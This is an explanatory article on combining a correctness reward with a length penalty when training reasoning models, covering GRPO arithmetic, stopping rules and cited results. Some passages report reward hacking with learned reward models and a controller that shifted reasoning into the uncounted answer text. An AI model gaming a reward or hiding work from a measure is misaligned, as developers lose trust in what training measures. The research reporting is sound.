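# Rewarding language models for good answers with less reasoning: how to combine a quality reward with a length penalty

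## Background: reasoning models, controllers and how they are trained

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a mathematics question, it first writes a draft, often thousands of words long, in which it tries approaches, checks them and sometimes abandons them. It then gives the user a short answer. Much of the later research builds on OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. The drafts improve accuracy on hard problems, but they also make the model slower and more expensive to use, because it produces text one small piece at a time and many drafts continue well past the point where it could have answered correctly.

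Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, is one way to shorten a model's reasoning. The developer has the model attempt many questions, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score rises with the quality of the answer and falls with the length of the reasoning, training should favour reasoning that improves the answer enough to justify its length. In practice, the result depends heavily on how the developer combines the two parts of the score and on the arithmetic of the training method.

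### The reasoning trace and how it ends

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reasoning trace is the sequence of tokens the model writes to work out a problem before its final answer. In DeepSeek's R1 models, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one marker opens the trace and another closes it.

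The closing marker, or end-of-thinking token, is an entry in the model's vocabulary. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) point out in *Settle* that it competes for probability with all the other tokens at each step. Drawing it ends the reasoning and begins the answer, and training can raise or lower the probability that this happens. If the model never draws it, the trace ends only when something outside the model cuts it off, usually a cap on length. DeepSeek set the cap at 32,768 tokens for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and doubled it after 8,200 training steps. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

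### Overthinking and underthinking

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution gave the answer, 5, in 39 tokens. They called this problem overthinking, meaning heavy computation on simple questions for very little benefit. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model repeated itself more on easy problems, where repetition was least useful. It averaged 3.7 solutions per response on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, although the harder problems took more tokens overall.

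"Underthinking" has two meanings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the word for models that drop a promising line of thought too soon. This kind of underthinking makes traces longer. In one of the paper's examples, QwQ reached a workable approach within 411 tokens, abandoned it, went through 25 lines of thought in all and finished with a guess after 7,681 tokens. More recent work tends to use the word for reasoning that is too short. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to abnormally brief or missing reasoning on questions that need some.

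In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) treat further reasoning as worthwhile at any point in a trace only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. They define overthinking as continuing when it no longer does, and underthinking as stopping while it still does. Underthinking is the failure that a length penalty can cause, and "premature termination" is a less ambiguous name for it. On this definition, a wrong answer after a short trace is not necessarily premature, since more reasoning might not have helped. The right length also depends on the model and on what the trace already contains, not just on the question. A problem that is trivial for a strong model may need long reasoning from a weak one, and a problem that needed long reasoning at the start needs almost none once the trace contains a solution.

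### Two kinds of controller

The controller is whatever determines whether reasoning continues or stops. In the simplest arrangement, it is the reasoner itself, the model that writes the trace and the answer. The probability the reasoner assigns to its end-of-thinking token sets how likely it is to stop at each point. Training it to reason more briefly therefore changes the same network that solves the problems.

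The alternative is a separate model that reads the trace as it is generated and steers a frozen reasoner, whose weights don't change during training. The MetaCtrl system of Wen and colleagues uses a controller with 4 billion parameters. Generation pauses at paragraph breaks, and the controller picks one of four actions: continue, reason more concisely, skip to the necessary steps, or stop. Every action except "continue" adds a short piece of text to the trace, which the reasoner then reads as part of its context. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the controller selects one of seven strategies, such as planning, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step to match. The reasoner can still end the trace itself by producing its end-of-thinking token before the controller has chosen to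 conclude.

Wen and colleagues argue for a separate controller because training the reasoner for brevity may disturb its ability to solve problems, and because one controller can serve several reasoners without retraining. Brown and colleagues found evidence for the opposite view. They trained a reasoner to decide when to stop and compared it with a separate controller trained on the same labels, with the reasoner frozen. On MATH-500, the self-stopping reasoner scored 3.85 percentage points higher and used 28.1% fewer tokens. However, the separate controller was an LSTM, an older type of network, so the result is only weak evidence about controllers that are language models.

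### Rewards for the quality of an answer

Both kinds of controller need a quality reward, the part of the score that depends on the answer. Developers can compute it automatically for mathematics and programming. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek required R1-Zero to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, its code had to pass a set of tests. DeepSeek gave a second reward, with equal weight, to responses that enclosed their reasoning in the required markers.

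No program can check whether an essay is good or advice is helpful. For such tasks, developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people (or another AI system in their place) would prefer. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier model had judged. The company kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to limit any bias the reward model might have towards longer text.

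A model trained on a learned reward can find ways of raising its score that the designer did not intend, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking. DeepSeek observed this and did not use learned reward models when training on reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training R1, it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. An automatic checker is harder to fool, but it usually inspects only the final output.

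The length problem starts with that limitation. Rewards of this kind arrive once, at the end of the response, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps to this sparseness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a checker that looks only at correctness gives the same reward to a right answer of 50 tokens as to one of 2,000.

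### GRPO step by step

Most work on reasoning length uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy is the model being trained, which gives each possible next token a probability. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward, and uses that prediction to measure whether an attempt did better or worse than expected. GRPO avoids training the second network by comparing attempts at the same question with each other.

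1. The policy makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at one question. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.
2. A checker or reward model scores each one, giving rewards r₁, r₂ and so on.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The outcome is the rollout's advantage:

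   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

5. The update makes the tokens of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If QwQ had produced its answer to 2 + 3 during training and the answer had earned a positive advantage, each of the 862 tokens after the solution would have received as much credit as each of the 39 that solved the problem.

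Take a group of four rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rollout | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1,000 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Right, long | 3,000 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5 and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (This standard deviation divides by the number of rollouts, four. Dividing by three instead gives advantages of ±0.87.) The calculation doesn't use the token counts, so length has no direct effect on the advantages. They would stay the same if the 1,000 and the 3,000 were swapped, or if every length were multiplied by ten.

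If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every score would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that with eight rollouts per question, such groups would make up 44% of all groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. When the reward also depends on length, a group of all-right answers can still produce nonzero advantages, because right answers of different lengths get different scores.

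### Leaving out the divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. A single right answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. The method therefore gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), computes advantages by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the four rollouts above get +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

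This effect is easy to overstate. Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards under GRPO and to the square of it under Dr. GRPO, so evenly split groups have the most influence under both. Other things equal, a group of sixteen rollouts with eight right answers moves the model about twice as far as one with a single right answer under GRPO, and about four times as far under Dr. GRPO. Wen and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both train their separate controllers without dividing by the standard deviation, and apply the advantage only to the tokens that the controller wrote.

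Dr. GRPO also removes a division by length. The original GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a longer rollout gets a smaller share of the advantage. In the example, each token of the short right answer gets three times the upward push of a token in the long right answer. Each token of the 500-token wrong answer gets eight times the downward push of a token in the 4,000-token one. Liu and colleagues concluded that this averaging favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, and that it causes part of the well-known growth of traces during training. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer. Its effect on accuracy may be slight. In a small test on grade-school mathematics, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, against 52.6% for the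 standard method, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

The averaging is probably not the only cause of growth. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that responses get longer even on questions the model always answers correctly. All advantages are zero on those questions, so the habit must carry over from training on others. In the trillion-parameter training runs of *Ring-Zero* (2026), raising the length cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased the reward only slightly. Growth can also accompany real learning. As R1-Zero's traces lengthened, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Dr. GRPO removes an accidental incentive to write long wrong answers, but it still rewards only correctness, so a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns the same reward as one of 3,000. To favor the shorter answer,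 the designer has to penalize length.

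## Setting the price: when more reasoning is worth its cost

The simplest penalty is a fixed price for every token. Let A be the quality reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the number of tokens in the trace and λ the price of a token. Then

reward = A − λL

The length term is λL, where the penalty coefficient λ sets how strongly length counts against quality. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) train a controller on this reward and interpret λ as the gain in confidence that justifies one more token. If λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, another 200 tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point. Subtracting a length penalty is the usual choice, but *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) instead shrinks the reward by a constant factor at each checkpoint.

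### The stopping rule

At any point in a trace, the controller can stop and answer with its current chance of being right, or write more tokens and decide again later. The continuation value is the expected reward from writing at least one more step and then stopping at the best point, minus the length penalty for the extra tokens. The best policy stops as soon as the current chance of a right answer is at least as high as the continuation value. Tokens already written don't affect the comparison, because their penalty is the same either way.

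Take a question on which a model's chance of a right answer changes with the length of its trace as follows.

| Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Reward at 0.05 per thousand | Reward at 0.35 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | **0.72** | 0.12 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.71 | −0.19 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.55 |

With a length penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the best stopping point is 2,000 tokens, because the third thousand would add only 0.04 to the chance of a right answer. With a penalty of 0.35, it is best to answer at once, since even the first thousand tokens add only 0.30. With a penalty below 0.04, the best stopping point is 3,000 tokens. It never reaches 4,000, even with no penalty, because the fourth thousand makes the answer slightly worse.

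A model trained with the higher length penalty that learns to answer immediately, and is right 40% of the time, has found the best policy for that reward. By Wen and colleagues' definition, it isn't stopping prematurely, because the penalty for further reasoning would outweigh the gain in accuracy. If users would gladly have waited for an answer with an 82% chance of being right, the developer set the penalty too high. A better training algorithm would only reach the same policy sooner. When accuracy falls under a length penalty, it's worth first checking whether the reward rose or fell.

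Developers can measure a curve like this one. Ehab and colleagues cut each trace after every paragraph, made the model answer without further reasoning, and graded each answer.

### Origins in the theory of metareasoning

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the rule to 1968, when Matheson proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision, and the statistician I. J. Good independently suggested controlling chess search in this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea from the late 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their "value of computation" as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning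 for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this principle to reasoning traces.

In 2016, Alex Graves added a similar penalty, called a "ponder cost", to the training loss of a recurrent neural network, so that each extra step of computation on an input increased the loss. In PonderNet, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, the network learns a probability of halting at each step, and training pushes the number of steps towards a distribution chosen in advance.

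The older theory also sets an upper limit on how much reasoning is worthwhile at a given price. Reasoning cannot raise the chance of a right answer above 1, so under the best policy the expected number of further tokens is at most (1 − current chance) / λ. Hay and colleagues prove a general form of this bound. For the question in the table, the limit at the start is 12,000 tokens at the lower price and about 1,700 at the higher one. This limit applies only to the average, so individual traces can run longer.

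### Why one step ahead is not far enough

In the table, each thousand tokens adds less than the one before, so a controller could find the best stopping point by checking whether the next thousand would add more than its length penalty. This check can fail when progress comes late. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.1 at the start, 0.1 after 1,000 tokens, 0.1 after 2,000 and 0.9 after 3,000, as might happen when a proof only works once its last step is in place. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a controller that looks only one step ahead stops at once, because the first thousand tokens add nothing, and earns 0.10. Continuing to the end earns 0.75. Using all 3,000 tokens is better than stopping at once for any penalty below about 0.27 per thousand.

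Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), evaluated each computation as if it were the last one. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, although their Othello program based on it soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy continues whenever this one-step rule does, so the rule never stops too late. It can still stop too early, even when the penalty on computation is set correctly.

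The chance that the current answer is right is also not enough to decide whether to keep reasoning. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that is unsure of its answer may be close to a better one or may have nothing to gain from continuing. It may also have a right answer that further reasoning will overturn. Ehab and colleagues used the contrast between the two unsure cases to prove that a fixed confidence threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. To illustrate their construction, suppose two unfinished traces are equally common, and the current answer in each has a 0.10 chance of being right. One will certainly reach the right answer after another 1,000 tokens, while the other will run for 20,000 more tokens and end with a wrong answer.

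With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the best policy continues the promising trace for a reward of 0.95 and stops the hopeless one for a reward of 0.10, which averages 0.525. A threshold treats the two traces alike because their current chances of success are equal, so it averages 0.10 if it stops both and −0.025 if it continues both.

How often real traces look like this has to be measured. On MATH-500, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the controller of Ehab and colleagues scored 78.1% using 1,325 tokens. A classifier of the same design that stopped when its confidence passed a threshold scored 76.9% using 2,247. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes shorter traces, a threshold on the output of a separate checking model did as well as their controller, with average accuracies of 82.9% and 82.7% at almost the same length.

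Ni and colleagues predict four things from the reasoner's internal activity: whether its current answer is right, whether its final answer will be right, whether it will have a right answer at any later point, and whether its current answer matches its final one. Adding either of the last two predictions improved stopping decisions over using the first two alone. Changing the price of a token changes the value of each outcome but not its probability, so the developer can keep the predictor and refit only the small rule that turns its predictions into a decision.

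### A cap on average length is a price in disguise

Developers often know how many tokens they can afford and have no idea what a token is worth. They can set a token budget B and look for the policy with the highest quality among those whose average length stays within it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, start from this problem. The standard method for such constraints, due to Lagrange, replaces the cap with a charge for exceeding it:

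maximise E[A] − λ(E[L]/B − 1)

Here E is the average over questions and rollouts, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given λ and B, the −1 adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is the average of A − (λ/B)L, the original reward with a penalty of λ/B per token.

The developer doesn't need to know the multiplier in advance, because training can find it. After each batch of rollouts with mean length L̄, the method updates it:

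λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1)

The step size η is small, and the method keeps λ between zero and a ceiling. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and η = 0.002, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.001, and one that averages 1,500 lowers it by 0.0005. If the model stays under the budget for long enough, λ falls to zero and training becomes ordinary GRPO.

In the example with diminishing gains, a cap of 2,000 tokens leads to the same policy as any price between 0.04 and 0.12 per thousand tokens. If the cap is instead an average of 1,500, the best policy is to stop at 1,000 tokens half the time and at 2,000 the other half. The matching price, which economists call a shadow price, is 0.12, and at that price both stopping points give the same reward, 0.58. *CLAUSE* (2025) states the general result that the multiplier at the optimum equals the accuracy gained per unit of extra budget. Here, raising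 the average cap by 100 tokens would add 0.012 to accuracy. For caps of 3,000 or more, the price is zero.

The equivalence holds for a cap on average tokens, but not for a limit on each attempt. In the example where the answer arrives late, a cap of 1,500 tokens on the average lets the controller run half its attempts to 3,000 tokens and answer the rest immediately, which gives an accuracy of 0.50. Limiting every attempt to 1,500 tokens leaves accuracy at 0.10.

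It also describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues penalized every token in this way, the outputs of their 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank to almost nothing early in training. They switched to penalizing only tokens above a budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, while average length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. (The average can exceed the budget because the benchmark questions are not the training questions.) A budget of 1,000 gave 47.1% accuracy with 1,643 tokens. The tighter budget therefore saved 819 more tokens but lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, or about 0.04 per thousand tokens with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. A developer who values a thousand tokens at less than that would do better with the looser budget.

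The constraint can also be placed on performance. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) sets a minimum performance level and shortens the reasoning as far as that minimum allows. Its multiplier penalizes performance below the minimum, and the method keeps reducing the length budget while performance holds up. This suits a developer who can say what accuracy a product needs and wants to reach it with as little reasoning as possible.

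### Reading a price against the length of the task

The size of a per-token penalty is hard to judge without multiplying it by the length of a typical trace. Ehab and colleagues trained separate stopping policies for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at a range of per-token penalties. They tested the policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

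| Price per thousand tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 88.7% | 1,219 | 48.0% | 9,873 |
| 0 | 88.3% | 658 | 47.1% | 9,190 |
| 0.01 | 88.3% | 563 | 45.7% | 8,561 |
| 0.02 | 88.2% | 532 | 44.6% | 7,969 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 496 | 41.2% | 6,412 |
| 0.10 | 87.8% | 480 | 33.0% | 3,516 |

A length-penalty rate of 0.10 looks harmless on GSM8K, but on AIME it lowers accuracy from 47.1% to 33.0%. The reward favours shorter reasoning despite this loss. At that rate, an uncut AIME trace incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost as much as the reward for a right answer, and has a 48% chance of being right. Its average reward is about −0.51, whereas a model that answered at once and was always wrong would average close to zero. The policy trained at 0.10 still averages −0.02 on AIME, so by its own reward it reasons too long.

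These figures come from tests in which the model had to give only a final answer once the controller stopped the trace. When the model could write its answer freely, it often kept reasoning in the answer. In that setting, AIME accuracy at the highest price was 44.2%, with 3,601 tokens in the trace and 5,220 in the answer. The controller had mostly moved the reasoning into the answer, where its length wasn't counted. L should therefore count everything the model writes.

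### The break-even accuracy ratio

A developer can calculate before training how much accuracy a reward allows the model to lose. The break-even accuracy ratio is the fraction of its current accuracy that the model must keep for shorter reasoning to earn the same reward as its current, longer reasoning. If the model keeps more than that fraction, shorter reasoning earns a higher reward, so training tends to push the model towards it even when the loss in accuracy is large.

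Suppose the reward is c for a right answer, w for a wrong answer, and c plus a full brevity bonus b for a right answer that is also short. Let p be the accuracy of long reasoning, which gets no bonus, and q the accuracy of short reasoning, which gets the full bonus when the answer is right.

- The long way earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, which is w + p(c − w).
- The short way earns q(c + b) + (1 − q)w, which is w + q(c + b − w).

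Setting the two equal gives

q/p = (c − w) / (c + b − w)

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the bonus is 0.5, the ratio is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A model that is right 90% of the time can then fall to 60% without losing reward, if its answers become short enough to earn the full bonus. Cutting the bonus to 0.1 raises the ratio to 0.91. Keeping the bonus at 0.5 but scoring a wrong answer −1 raises it to 2/2.5, or 0.80.

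When every token carries the same penalty λ, whether the answer is right or wrong, the break-even ratio q/p depends on the model's starting accuracy p. If the shorter way of answering saves S tokens, it earns the same average reward as the longer way when its accuracy q equals p − λS, so the ratio is 1 − λS/p. If λS is 0.2, a model with 90% accuracy can lose about a fifth of its right answers without lowering its average reward, and a model with 20% accuracy can lose all of them.

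A common safeguard is to make sure that every right answer, however long, scores above every wrong one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues choose the ceiling on their multiplier to ensure this. The safeguard ranks individual answers but does not set the break-even ratio. In the example with a bonus of 0.5, the worst right answer beats the best wrong one by a full point, yet the model can still raise its average reward by giving shorter answers, even if it loses a third of its accuracy. The ranking compares answers that already exist, whereas the ratio compares two ways of producing them, and the shorter way may produce fewer right answers.

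### A price that was too high

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a case we can check with this arithmetic. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B, a small model already taught to reason through grade-school problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus 0.005 per token. The last column is their accuracy minus 0.005 times their token count.

| GSM8K | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
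|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| After 30 steps | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| After 50 steps | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

The model lost a third of its accuracy, but its reward rose because it used 49 fewer tokens. That saving added 0.245 to the reward, so accuracy could fall to 29.4%, or 0.55 of its starting level, before the gain disappeared. The model kept 0.66 of its starting accuracy. The optimisation worked on this benchmark, but the length penalty per token was too high, so training found a less accurate policy that scored better.

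Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer without any reasoning, and it scored 21.2% on GSM8K. Ignoring the few tokens of the answer itself, it would have had no length penalty, so its average reward would have been about 0.21. Full reasoning raises the model's accuracy to 53.9%, but at 0.005 per token the added penalty is larger than the gain in reward. The two versions would receive the same average reward at a penalty of about 0.004 per token.

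The accuracy lost per token removed between checkpoints gives a rough idea of a safer length penalty. Over the first 30 steps, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points and length by 30.2 tokens, a loss of 0.0041 per token. Over the next 20, accuracy fell by 6.0 points and length by 18.8 tokens, or 0.0032 per token. With a penalty of 0.003 per token, both checkpoints would have earned less reward than the original model, so training would have had no incentive to reach either. This estimate uses only the policies that training visited, so a better policy might justify a different penalty.

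Results on the other benchmarks are mostly similar. By the same calculation, average reward rose on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On MultiArith, where the model began at 97.8% accuracy, it rose from 0.77 to 0.78 after 30 steps and then fell to 0.75. Training can raise the average reward over all the training questions while lowering it on a particular group of them. Training can also shorten answers on a larger scale while the reward falls, for reasons other than the size of the length penalty.

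Xie and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that a length penalty on written reasoning is not enough, and that compressing part of the reasoning into the model's internal representations works better. The comparison is weaker than it looks because their own method trained on a different reward, which subtracted 0.01 per token and only for right answers. The Llama run is good evidence against a penalty of 0.005 for traces of 78 tokens, but it shows little about what a lower penalty would have done.

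### Accuracy can peak at an intermediate length

All these calculations need a curve of accuracy against length. In the invented curve above, accuracy peaked and then fell as length increased. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for such a peak in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and the smallest on programming as well. Within each setting, they varied the method and strength of length control while keeping the training data, number of steps and 16,000-token cap the same.

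The experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B compared three methods that favour shorter answers with two baselines that have no explicit penalty. The experiments on the two Qwen3 models and on the programming task used one penalty method and one baseline. A fourth method, which trains only on the shortest rollouts in each group, did not shorten the answers when the researchers tried to reproduce it.

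In many settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalized version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalized one scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The DeepSeek model's accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks, under all three penalty methods, and on both programming benchmarks.

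On AIME 2025, the hardest of the benchmarks, however, both Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest answers tested, one from 27.4% to 35.6% accuracy and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalized baseline matched or slightly beat the best penalized version.

In tests on the DeepSeek model, Nohara and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens, so the peak wasn't explained by long answers running out of room. The decline at short lengths also remained when they compared all versions after equal training time, which gave the short-answer models more steps. That ruled out the explanation that heavily penalized models did badly because they had trained on less text.

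Their own explanation comes from sampling each problem many times (64 for AIME). Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that give an answer other than the most frequent one. An invented example with two problems and ten samples of each shows how the two measures can diverge.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Accuracy per sample | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
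|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 10 right | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Long answers | 7 right, 3 scattered | 5 right, 5 scattered | 60% | 100% | 40% |

The long-answer model's most common answer is correct on both problems, yet a single attempt is more likely to be wrong. Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in most settings. As answers grew longer, mode accuracy kept rising even where accuracy per sample had stalled or begun to fall, because the samples varied more while their most common answer became more likely to be correct. At very short lengths the samples often varied widely too, but there the model had not yet converged on an answer.

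The best reasoning length therefore depends on how people will use the model. People who sample many answers and take the most common one may benefit from longer reasoning than people who take the first answer, but they also pay for every sample. Training usually rewards each attempt separately, so it measures the accuracy of single answers, which peaks at a shorter length.

In this case, the length penalty seems to have corrected a drift in training as well as saving tokens. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when trained with the penalty and 19.5% without it, even though rewarding correctness alone gave it no reason to prefer the less accurate policy. However, each point on these curves is a separately trained model, and the penalty may have changed how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons. Cutting the unpenalized model's traces at 6,600 tokens would therefore not necessarily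 produce the same gain. The best penalty strength also varied with the method and the model, and Nohara and colleagues had to find it by trying a range of values, so developers cannot simply copy a setting from the study.

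## Formulas for the length term

A coefficient of 0.2 has different effects in different formulas, because the formula determines how much one more token lowers the reward at each length and whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers. Most of the formulas below date from early 2025. Their inventors tested them on models that are now old and mostly small, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the formulas are still in use. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), for example, compares its own method with a hard limit, a soft limit and a relative penalty, all from 2025.

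### A flat charge per token

The simplest formula is the fixed penalty per token from the previous section, A − λL, which applies equally to right and wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the length part of a rollout's score becomes λ(L̄ − L), where L̄ is the average length in the group, and only differences in length within a group matter. If λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, the penalties for two rollouts differ by 0.01 when their lengths differ by 200 tokens, and by 0.5 when their lengths differ by 10,000. The pressure to be brief is therefore greatest on questions where lengths vary widely, which tend to need long reasoning.

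Besides choosing λ, the developer has to decide whether to apply the length penalty to wrong answers. If the model gets a question wrong in every rollout, the rewards differ only because of length, so a penalty that applies to all answers gives the highest reward to the shortest wrong answer.

### Length relative to other rollouts

A developer can avoid setting a price in tokens by comparing each rollout with the others for the same question. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used

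length reward = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. The shortest gets 0.5, the longest −0.5, and one halfway between them 0. Right answers receive this amount in full. Wrong answers receive it only when it is negative, so they lose by being long but gain nothing by being shorter than the halfway point. The team multiplied the result by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness.

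The penalty per token depends on the gap in length between the shortest and longest rollouts. With a weight of 1, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 0.03 if the gap is 3,500 tokens, and by 0.29 if it is 350. A single very long rollout can widen the gap so much that the others get nearly equal rewards.

The penalty slowed early learning, so the team switched it on only after an initial period of training without it. A short-reasoning version of the model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with 3,272 tokens per answer, while the long-reasoning version scored 77.5%. The team also lowered the length limit when training the short version, so the result isn't due to the formula alone.

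Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalized only right answers, which makes theirs a correct-only length term:

reward = A × (1 − α · σ((L − μ) / s))

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to that question, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The penalty reduces the reward for a right answer by α/2 if its length is average, and by less than α even if it is the longest. Since α is below 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. An extra token reduces the reward most when the answer is near the average length, and very little when it is far from it.

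Standardizing the lengths keeps the formula from penalizing right answers more on hard questions, where they are all long, than on easy ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that standardizing also hides the actual lengths. With only two right answers, for example, the standardized lengths are −1 and +1 whether the answers differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. The paper instead uses the length L directly, in a term α/L^γ that changes quickly among short answers and slowly among long ones.

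Arora and Zanette prove that the policy with the highest reward is as accurate as one trained for accuracy alone. The proof assumes that the model can learn to answer every question correctly every time, so length only affects how correct answers are ranked. It doesn't cover the case where a shorter way of reasoning is right less often than a longer one, which a real model may face.

The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps on 3,200 problems. With α = 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point from 93%. On AIME 2024, α = 0.2 cut the length from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. Some of this reduction came from reinforcement learning itself, which shortened answers even at α = 0. Compared with that run, α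 = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME, so reasoning shrank most on the easy questions. At α = 0.4, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped more.

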